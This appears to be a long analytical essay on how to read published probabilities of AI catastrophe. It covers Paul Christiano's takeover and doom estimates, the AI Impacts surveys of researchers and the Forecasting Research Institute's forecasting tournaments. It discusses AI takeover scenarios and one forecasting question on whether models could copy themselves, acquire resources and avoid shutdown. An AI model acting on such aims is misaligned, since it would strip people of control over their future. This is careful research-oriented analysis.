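Paul Christiano gave a separate probability for each event, whereas Hinton has attached the same range, 10% to 20%, to several. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In April 2023 he told the Bankless podcast that there might be a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, as Fortune (2023) reported. That month he also published a short post, *My views on "doom"*, largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. He wrote that people often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and that this question had many versions with different answers.

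Christiano put the probability of AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. The forum post *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reprints the parts that make up each figure.

| Event | Starting point of the clock | Figure |
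|---|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | None stated | **22%** |
| By AI systems that humans build | None; includes takeovers before human mental work is obsolete | 15% |
| By smarter AI that those systems build | None; "some day further down the line" | 7% |
| **Most humans die** | Arrival of powerful AI, then ten years | **20%** |
| Because of a takeover | The same | 11% |
| For other reasons, such as a more destructive war | The same | 9% |
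| **Humanity irreversibly damages its future** | Arrival of powerful AI, then ten years | **46%** |
| Through a takeover | The same | 22% |
| Through extinction without a takeover | The same | 9% |
| In some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | The same | 15% |

Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half. The outcome he gave a 20% probability therefore involves far more deaths than the 10% of humanity often used to define a catastrophe, but not necessarily extinction. The outcome he gave 46% is close to what Ord calls existential catastrophe, except that it also includes disasters that AI contributes to without directly causing. Christiano's examples are people driving themselves crazy or making unwise commitments while technology changes very fast.

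### Why the figures cannot be added

Adding the three main figures gives 88%, which is not the probability of anything. A takeover that kills most people appears in all three, so the sum counts it three times. Readers found the overlaps hard enough to follow that several of them drew diagrams. Splitting the future into outcomes that exclude one another makes the structure easier to see:

| What happens | Probability | Part of the 22%? | Part of the 20%? | Part of the 46%? |
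|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity damages its future in another way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

The table also implies some conditional probabilities that Christiano did not state. If AI takes over, there is about a 50% chance (11/22) that most people die within the ten years. If humanity ruins its future, there is about a 52% chance (24/46) that AI never took over. Some lists give only the 46%, which could easily lead readers to think Christiano considered a takeover about as likely as not.

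One commenter had made the opposite mistake, thinking that Christiano's estimate for the 46% event was closer to 20% than to 50%. The commenter's own estimate for that event was 80% to 90%. Much of the disagreement he had imagined came from comparing his number for every kind of ruined future with Christiano's number for a narrower event.

The divisions in the table are only approximate. The takeover figure has no time limit, but all of it is included in the 46%, which covers only the first ten years after powerful AI is built. When a reader asked about this, Christiano said that almost all of the takeover risk fell within those ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the rest. Deaths can also come later than the takeover that causes them. Another commenter pointed out that if there were a further 3% chance of a takeover killing most people after the ten years, the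 chance of mass death given a takeover would be 64% (14/22), not 50%.

The 9% is Christiano's probability that most humans die without a takeover. He treated this outcome as if it were extinction, and he admitted that this was imprecise. A war that killed 60% of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would count toward the 20% but not the 46%.

### A clock that starts when powerful AI arrives

Christiano's 20% covers a period that begins when powerful AI arrives, so it depends little on when he expects that to happen. If he had decided in 2024 that powerful AI would come ten years later than he had thought, the 20% could have stayed the same, but any probability he had given for the same outcome by 2050 would have had to fall.

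This kind of horizon has drawbacks, though. If powerful AI never arrives, the ten years never begin and nobody can score the forecast. Two observers might also disagree about when the ten years began, because machines are likely to make human labour obsolete in some jobs long before others. And a takeover could happen before the ten years begin. Christiano's 15% explicitly includes such cases, although the 46% that contains it officially covers only the ten years after powerful AI arrives.

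Converting the 20% into a figure for 2050 requires several more estimates, most importantly the chance of powerful AI arriving in each year. Later in 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Christiano and summarised his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel didn't specify what level of AI these figures referred to, so they may not match the "powerful AI" of the post.

Suppose they do match, and a reader adds an invented 60% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2050. She treats the 20% as the risk if powerful AI arrives, regardless of when, and spreads both the arrivals in the 2040s and the deaths evenly over their ten years. AI that arrives by 2040 contributes 40% × 20%, or 8%. For AI that arrives in the 2040s, on average only five of the ten years after arrival fall before 2050, so it contributes 20% × 20% × ½, or 2%. Her total risk by 2050 is 10%. A second reader accepts the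 same 20% but expects AI sooner, with an 80% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2050, so his total is 17%.

The two readers' figures for 2100 are nearly the same. If she gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2090 and a 92% chance by 2100, her figure is about 18%. If he gives it a 98% chance by both dates, his is just under 20%. Most of their disagreement about timing doesn't affect the figures when the deadline is this late.

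Both calculations leave out deaths more than ten years after powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2030 and most people die in 2045, the disaster counts towards "by 2050" but not towards Christiano's 20%. A commenter on the post missed this when he used the post to criticise Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Buterin had put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, which implies that at least three quarters of doomed futures end in extinction by 2050. The commenter divided Christiano's 20% by his 46% and concluded that Christiano would put that share below 43%. He then lowered it to perhaps 30%, because the 20% includes cases where most people die but some survive, and added that a late arrival of AI could reduce it further. These corrections are sensible, but 43% was not a true upper limit, because extinction could come before 2050 but more than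 ten years after powerful AI.

### Half a significant figure

Christiano warned readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". Even when rounded to one significant figure, the 22% and the 20% both become 20%, and the 46% becomes 50%. The second digits are there mainly so that the parts add up.

He also said that his answers change from day to day, perhaps from 50% to 66% to 33%, usually without his having learned anything new. A swing from 33% to 66% is larger than the gap between his figures for takeover and for a ruined future, so comparing a takeover estimate from one day with a ruined-future estimate from another could give almost any result.

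The figures were best guesses that he used to communicate his beliefs, not the output of a calibrated model. Only the 15% probability of takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his daily work. He didn't recommend that anyone defer to that number, and "definitely" not to any of the others.

In the comments, Christiano explained that he had assumed in his figures that people would do their best to prevent the danger. With no effort to avoid a takeover, he would raise the 15% to about 50%. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80% to 90% likely. He considered "no effort" seriously ambiguous, as Ord had found "business as usual" to be, because it's hard to separate policy from the precautions a company takes to make a product that works.

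### "High risk" within three years

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks that Hinton hosts in Toronto, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover, under which AI systems would run the world as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military.

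The opening sentence contained no number, but Christiano gave several that autumn:

| Occasion | Event | Horizon | Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post, April 2023 | AI takeover | No date | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| Board statement, September 2026 | Loss of control | One year; three years | None | 4%; 15% |
| Lecture, 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | None stated | "High risk" |
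| The same lecture | AI takeover | Three years | The fastest possible development | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Podcast, 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

The September figures come from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, where he called them "all-things-considered" and again said he had no precise model behind them. They imply that the danger grows, because after a first year at 4%, the hazard rate has to average about 6% a year over the next two years for the total to reach 15%.

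Christiano's view of the timing changed. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the danger had gone from hypothetical, at some point in the future, to severe within 6 to 12 months. Multiplying his 2023 figures for AI by 2030 (15%) and takeover (22%) gives roughly a 3% chance of takeover by 2030, whereas in September 2026 he put loss of control by September 2029 at 15%. His reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

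As with Carlsmith's revision, though, these figures don't show whether Christiano had come to think that powerful AI would be more dangerous once it exists. His old 22% risk combined with a 68% chance that powerful AI arrives within three years would give 15%, but so would a 50% risk combined with a 30% chance of arrival. Someone who compared 22% with 15% and ignored the different time horizons might even conclude that he had become less worried.

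Christiano's most similar estimates from the two years are both near 50%. In 2023 he gave about 50% for takeover by AI that humans build if nobody tried to avoid it, and in 2026 he gave about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The 2026 figure is more alarming because it covers only three years, but both figures could reflect the same underlying risk if he is nearly certain that full speed would produce powerful AI within that time. The conditions also differ, since a company can race and still take some precautions.

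It's also unclear whether he grew more worried between September and mid-November. Constantin's headline gives Christiano's one-year estimate as "about 10%", which would be two and a half times the 4% in the board statement. But he said only that the risk was more like 10% than 1%. By ratio, 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1%, so he may have been describing the same estimate more loosely.

"High" is just as hard to convert into a probability. Most people would consider a 15% chance of losing control of the world high, even though they would call the same chance of rain low, so the word fits the September figure as well as a much larger one. Christiano hoped that government action would bring the risk below 50%, but thought it would still be "exceptionally high". The setting may also have affected his wording. Some commenters on the September statement thought he had softened his language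 because he was now a director, though another found it stark compared with his earlier writing. On Patel's podcast, he spoke as a private citizen.

At the lecture he made another claim that people could easily mistake for a probability. He said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). This ranks causes of death over a lifetime and gives no date. Suppose a listener has a 30% chance of dying in an AI accident, 25% from heart disease, 20% from cancer and 25% from rarer causes. An AI accident is then her most likely cause of death, although there's a 70% chance that she dies of something else. The line under Wells's headline, "AI will probably kill most of us", turns the ranking into a probability above 50%.

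## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers

Christiano could explain how his own figures fitted together. AI Impacts has asked thousands of AI researchers similar questions, but it gave different people different versions, and some of the results are hard to reconcile.

Between June and August 2022, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published at five conferences or in one journal, offering them $50 each, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those it could reach. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of both surveys. AI Impacts chose at random which questions each person saw, both to keep the questionnaire to about 15 minutes and to test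 how much the wording matters.

### Four questions about a very bad outcome

AI Impacts asked all respondents a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which it defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question began, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then indicated how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

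AI Impacts added more specific questions in 2022 to find out what people meant by "extremely bad". All of them began "What probability do you put on" and described the event as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the date:

1. "future AI advances causing" the event;
2. "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the event;
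3. "future AI advances causing" the event "within the next 100 years".

In 2022, some respondents received either the first or the second question. In 2023, AI Impacts added the third question, and gave the first to about half of the respondents and each of the other two to about a quarter.

| | Long-run effect of HLMI | AI advances | Loss of control | AI advances within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
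| Event | Anything "extremely bad" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Horizon | None | None | None | 100 years |
| Condition | HLMI exists at some point | None | None | None |

AI Impacts didn't mention future efforts to reduce the risk in any of its questions. It asked for "current best guesses", so respondents presumably allowed for the safety work and regulation they expected, as Ord does in his estimate of 1 in 10. It also didn't specify whether respondents should give independent impressions or all-things-considered credences, so Hinton could have answered with either of his figures.

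The next table combines numbers from Grace and colleagues with numbers from AI Impacts' page on the first of the two surveys, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 16.2% comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later study that reused one of the questions. A dash marks a number missing from the text of all three sources. The journal article shows the remaining means only as bars in a chart.

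| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Long-run effect of HLMI | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | 50% |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
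| AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against misreading it as 5% of researchers expecting a disaster. The median can also stay the same when many answers change. For the HLMI question, it was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the mean answer fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023 and the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell by ten percentage points.

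### A risk that is higher without the condition

In 2023, respondents put the risk at 9% on average when assuming that HLMI will exist, and at 16.2% without that assumption. AI Impacts assigned the second question at random, so the people who answered it were probably typical of those who answered the first, and most of them had answered both.

If the two questions were about the same event, these averages would be very odd. Someone might be 80% sure that HLMI will exist and put the risk at 9% if it does. By the law of total probability, they would then need to put the risk at 45% if it doesn't to reach 16.2% overall (7.2% + 9%). That view is possible, since a weaker AI might destroy humanity before anyone builds HLMI, but it would be unusual.

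More likely, people understood the events differently or answered differently because of the format. Some may have regarded permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad". People may also assign extinction a lower probability when they divide 100% among five outcomes than when they type a single number. Grace and colleagues take the similar answers as a sign that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined were extinction or something similar. The medians fit that reading better than the means do.

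Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some of the questions assume HLMI will eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. The 5% from the HLMI question is conditional, as he says, and anyone who quotes it without the assumption overstates what the respondents committed themselves to. But the medians for the questions without the assumption were 5% and 10%, so the assumption can't be what makes the risk look large.

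### No date, or a hundred years

If a person is consistent, their estimate with no time limit is at least as high as their estimate for the next 100 years. In 2023 the median was 5% for both, so subtracting one from the other would suggest that AI poses no risk after 2123.

Some respondents may believe something close to that. The combined forecast in the same survey was a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047, and a person who expects any disaster to follow soon afterwards would put nearly all of the risk inside the century. But different people answered the two questions, and comparing medians can miss differences in their answers. When most people choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, the median can stay at 5% even if many of the other answers change.

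When the question had no time limit, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41% when it had a 100-year limit. This difference doesn't appear in the medians, but it is in the right direction, since an event can't be more likely within 100 years than with no time limit. If the wording made no difference, random groups of these sizes would differ by six points or more only about one time in a hundred, so the deadline probably led some people to give lower answers.

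The loss-of-control question shows the opposite problem, a large jump in the median from a small change in the answers. On this question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher, only four points more than for AI advances in general, but enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A difference of four points would arise by chance about one time in ten. The medians alone would suggest that a catastrophe from losing control of AI is twice as likely as a catastrophe from AI of any kind, which is impossible because the second includes the first.

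No single person could consistently believe that, because every disaster caused by losing control of AI is also a disaster caused by AI. AI Impacts saw the same reversal in 2022 and offered two explanations. It could be chance, since the groups were small and made up of different people. Or a more specific story might seem more probable because it is easier to picture.

These answers are too coarse to show how much of the risk lies beyond 2123 or how much comes from loss of control. But they support the rougher conclusion in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that if the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% within 100 years, then that researcher's estimate for all time is at least 5%. Because this conclusion only sets a lower limit, it holds even if the answers are rounded a good deal.

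Undated estimates have other drawbacks. Two respondents could both answer 5% even if one puts the whole risk in the next thirty years and the other spreads it evenly over a thousand. The first one's risk for the next decade would then be more than thirty times greater. An undated forecast also can't be shown to have been too high, because the disaster could still be ahead however long humanity survives. Tim van Erven, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do and when. The 100-year version addresses his complaint about timing, but only about a quarter of the respondents saw it.

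The survey's forecasts don't supply the missing date. Multiplying the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 by the 5% risk if HLMI exists gives 2.5%, but like the products of the Future Fund's figures, this leaves the catastrophe undated and assumes that the risk is the same whenever HLMI arrives. The 2047 forecast is also for when HLMI will be feasible, not when anyone will build it, and it assumes that science continues without major disruption. The date is uncertain too. When AI Impacts asked the similar-sounding question of when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 2116.

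### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2022, 81 of the 162 people who answered the loss-of-control question gave a probability of 10% or more. This is the best-known result from these surveys, though it comes from one of the smallest groups of respondents. By spring 2023, prominent speakers were presenting it as the opinion of the whole field.

Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traced several versions of the claim in May 2023. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, wrote on his website that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that people would "go extinct from their inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Time* that half of them gave AI at least a 10% chance "of causing human extinction". According to Sundin, the historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed in the *New York Times* that over 700 top academics had answered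 the question.

Harris and Tegmark both replaced "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" with extinction alone, although people could survive disempowerment. Tegmark also left out the loss of control, so his claim covered every way AI might cause extinction. AI Impacts had asked a separate group about AI advances in general, and that group's median answer was 5%, so fewer than half gave 10% or more. Harari's 700 was roughly the number of people who took any part of the survey, more than four times the number who answered the question about loss of control.

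Sundin objected mainly to the numbers. He divided 162 by the 4,271 people whom AI Impacts had contacted, got a response rate of 4% for the question, and argued that nobody should draw far-reaching conclusions from the answers. He also complained that the speakers had picked the version with the higher median. To show how easily someone could pick an optimistic figure instead, he noted that 20% of those who answered the HLMI question gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while 9% gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. He suggested the mock headline "AI researchers: 50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise". That headline would have left out the assumption that HLMI exists, much as Tegmark left out the loss of control.

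The 4% response rate is misleading, as AI Impacts explained in its reply to critics. Only a random sample of respondents saw the loss-of-control question, and such a sample is smaller than the full group but no more biased. The relevant response rate for 2022 is therefore the overall 17%. With 162 answers, chance could move a result of 50% by about eight points in either direction. In the 2023 survey, 51% of a group four times as large gave a probability of 10% or more, which removed most of that doubt.

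AI Impacts also denied that questions about extinction had made people quit the survey, noting that 95% of respondents in 2023 finished it. This is less reassuring about the 2022 survey, on which the original claim was based, because only 73% finished that one. A stronger reply is that the 2023 median was still 5% among respondents who had thought only a little, or very little, about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Researchers already worried about AI therefore can't have produced the 5% by volunteering in large numbers, though this doesn't test the claim that half give 10% or more.

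AI Impacts largely accepts that popular accounts go too far in describing the event as extinction. It chose broader wording because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity's story, even if some people survived. It acknowledges that this leaves unclear how much of each respondent's probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind, and the group says that calling the results a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

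A defensible version of the claim has to specify which question was asked. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to AI leading to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. "Half" is therefore at the top of the range, and Sundin's criticism of the wording fits the later data better than his headline, which denies the claim outright.

### Surveys since 2023

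AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads it, told a user that the results should be out soon (AlexChalk, 2025). In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large survey of experts (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026).

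Newer surveys of AI researchers often measure attitudes or policy preferences rather than probabilities of catastrophe. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers about their attitudes to a range of issues. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Their probabilities of catastrophe can't be inferred from this preference. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 2% might want a slowdown because of that risk, while one who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown because they expect it to fail.

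*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people attending an event at Harvard for a probability. Their average before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023. The study adapted the AI Impacts question about AI advances, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Some people may have taken this to mean that nobody would try to slow AI down or control it, which would make their answers business-as-usual estimates. The study lists the added word as one possible reason for the gap, along with a self-selected audience, a choice of ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. Since all of these changed at once, the two averages don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

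## Worried and unworried forecasters answering the same question

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects, all answered the same questions about dangers to humanity. AI Impacts, by contrast, put different questions to similar people.

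The tournament had four stages, in which participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in teams. The institute gave prizes for good written reasons and paid people for persuading others. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, as Hadshar explains in a post on the AI results. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer those predictions were. This rewards people for knowing what others think, even though the others may be wrong.

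The table shows the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: nobody is left, or fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
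| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe was nearly six times as high. Comparing the experts' 12% for catastrophe with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, as if both were "the risk from AI", would inflate the gap to a factor of more than thirty.

The experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only 8 times for 2100, while the gap in percentage points grew from 0.02 to 2.6. Ratios between very small probabilities are unreliable. One reader of the announcement pointed out that when the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers,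 but that the effect probably mattered less for people used to thinking about probabilities.

The experts weren't a typical sample of their fields. Readers of the announcement noted that about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, reports that neither side "materially moved the other's views" in four months of discussion.

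### Twenty-two people and one definition

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time for each. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had each put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. The project tested whether the gap between the two groups would close. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided forecasters are in general.

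All 22 participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million. This is much narrower than Ord's definition, as it excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive in a working economy. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive, so their view of the danger may have changed less than their estimate did.

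| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Much of this change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 than they had expected.

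One of those three, who moved from 21% to 18%, had not really included regulation in the original forecast, so the 21% was closer to a business-as-usual figure than to an unconditional one. A sceptic doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher, which made the new figure more of an all-things-considered credence than an independent impression. The question specified the event and the time horizon, but participants had to decide for themselves what interventions to assume and whether to report an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence. Those choices changed individual answers, but by far too little to explain the difference between 0.12% and 20%.

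Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and afterwards each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. However, when the sceptics listed the other side's best arguments, they left out a notable one, the concerned group's argument that humanity survives only if many things go right. A reader pointed this out under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project.

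### What evidence by 2030 could change

Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, events that would change people's estimates if they happened, and tested the most promising as forecasting questions. Nearly all of these had a deadline of 2030. One of the best asked whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by then that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, the answer would have these effects:

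| METR's conclusion | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Models have these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| No such finding by 2030 | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close, on average, about 5% of the gap between the two forecasts, or roughly one percentage point. A "no" would narrow the gap by reassuring Yael, while a "yes" would widen it, because she would become much more worried and the less worried forecaster would hardly change his view.

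Even the 5% depends on using a compromise probability of about 22% for a "yes", between Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points. By the law of total probability, her two possible future estimates, weighted by her own probabilities, must average the 22.9% she holds now, so she can expect the answer to change her estimate but not to raise or lower it on average.

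The same rule limits how much the sceptics could expect their estimates to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of putting it at 1% or more in 2030, because a higher chance would imply a present risk above 0.1%. The typical sceptic therefore could not have expected the answer to any question about the next few years to bring them close to 20%.

The organisers asked how participants would respond if, by 2030, at least three of a group of five alignment researchers that included Christiano, Soares and Shah had halved their own risk estimates. The median concerned participant would then put the risk at 6%. The median sceptic's estimate would stay the same, because the sceptics didn't trust those researchers' judgement. Most participants expected that the researchers wouldn't lower their estimates this much, in which case the concerned group would become slightly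 more worried and the gap between the groups would probably widen.

People on the same side could also draw opposite conclusions from one event. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Vincent, from the concerned group, put the risk at 60% if it did and about 14% if it didn't, because such growth would mean very powerful AI existed. Stella, from the same group, put it at 1% if it did and about 20% if it didn't. She had noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she reasoned that growth that fast would show people had learned to control powerful systems. Quoting only their estimates for the high-growth case would make Vincent look sixty times as worried as Stella, but Vincent's overall estimate was 30% and Stella's was 10%.

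### A longer horizon and a wider event

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction from AI, the world's population falling below half its 2023 level, and well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale, on which the median country then scored about 5.7. The median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group.

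These totals come from the median probabilities that none of the outcomes would happen, which were 70% and 60%. The medians for separate periods give slightly different results.

| First bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The 30% and 40% are the better totals, because participants gave a direct answer about the whole thousand years. Both rest on the assumption that nothing other than AI wipes out humanity first, which is a substantial one over that length of time. Adding the three periods instead gives nearly equal totals, 39.6% for the sceptics and 39% for the concerned group, but the sceptics' four medians add up to nearly 110%, so they can't all describe one person's view.

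Between the original question and this one, the event and the horizon both changed. The organisers also asked about some wider events with the deadline still at 2100, which makes it possible to separate the two changes in part:

| Event | Horizon | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
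| Any of the bad outcomes | 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the bad outcomes | 3023 | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

Measured as a ratio, most of the convergence comes from widening the event. This cuts the ratio between the groups' forecasts from 167 to 4.6 with the deadline unchanged, and the longer horizon then cuts it to 1.3. Measured in percentage points, the wider event increases the disagreement, and only the longer horizon reduces it. Both descriptions are correct, so whether the groups disagree "mainly about timing" or "mainly about what counts" depends on which measure is used.

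The order of the steps could matter too. The organisers didn't ask for the probability of narrowly defined existential catastrophe over a thousand years, so the effect of the longer horizon alone is unknown. A follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament provides limited evidence. Hadshar reports that when participants assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, while the AI experts' rose from 6% to 7%. Adding a century without changing the event cut the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' from 6 to just over 2.

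That survey is less useful for measuring the effect of assuming AGI. The superforecasters who answered it had earlier given 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, so Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled their estimate. But the follow-up question, as she quotes it, asked for the probability of "human extinction" without specifying AI as the cause. In the main tournament, which did not assume AGI, the medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were the same as in the follow-up: 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts across all fields. Some of the rise may therefore come from including other causes of extinction.

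### Agreement on a total, disagreement about the future

The groups behind the 30% and 40% also feared different things. For the period before 2100, the sceptics worried mostly about a collapse in well-being. They gave 4% to one caused by people misusing AI, for example to run a surveillance state, and 2.5% to one caused by AI without anyone intending it. Their median for each route to extinction was 0.03% or less. The concerned group gave 12% to AI deliberately causing extinction and only 3% in total to the two kinds of collapse in well-being. The medians were closest on a question broad enough to include both groups' fears.

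Putting the original question in conditional form doesn't narrow the gap between the two groups. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If nearly all the risk comes from AI that powerful, dividing each group's original risk estimate by these figures gives a risk, if such AI arrives, of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Unlike Wallace and the software engineer who reviewed Carlsmith's report, the two groups can't attribute their disagreement to different views on whether the technology will exist.

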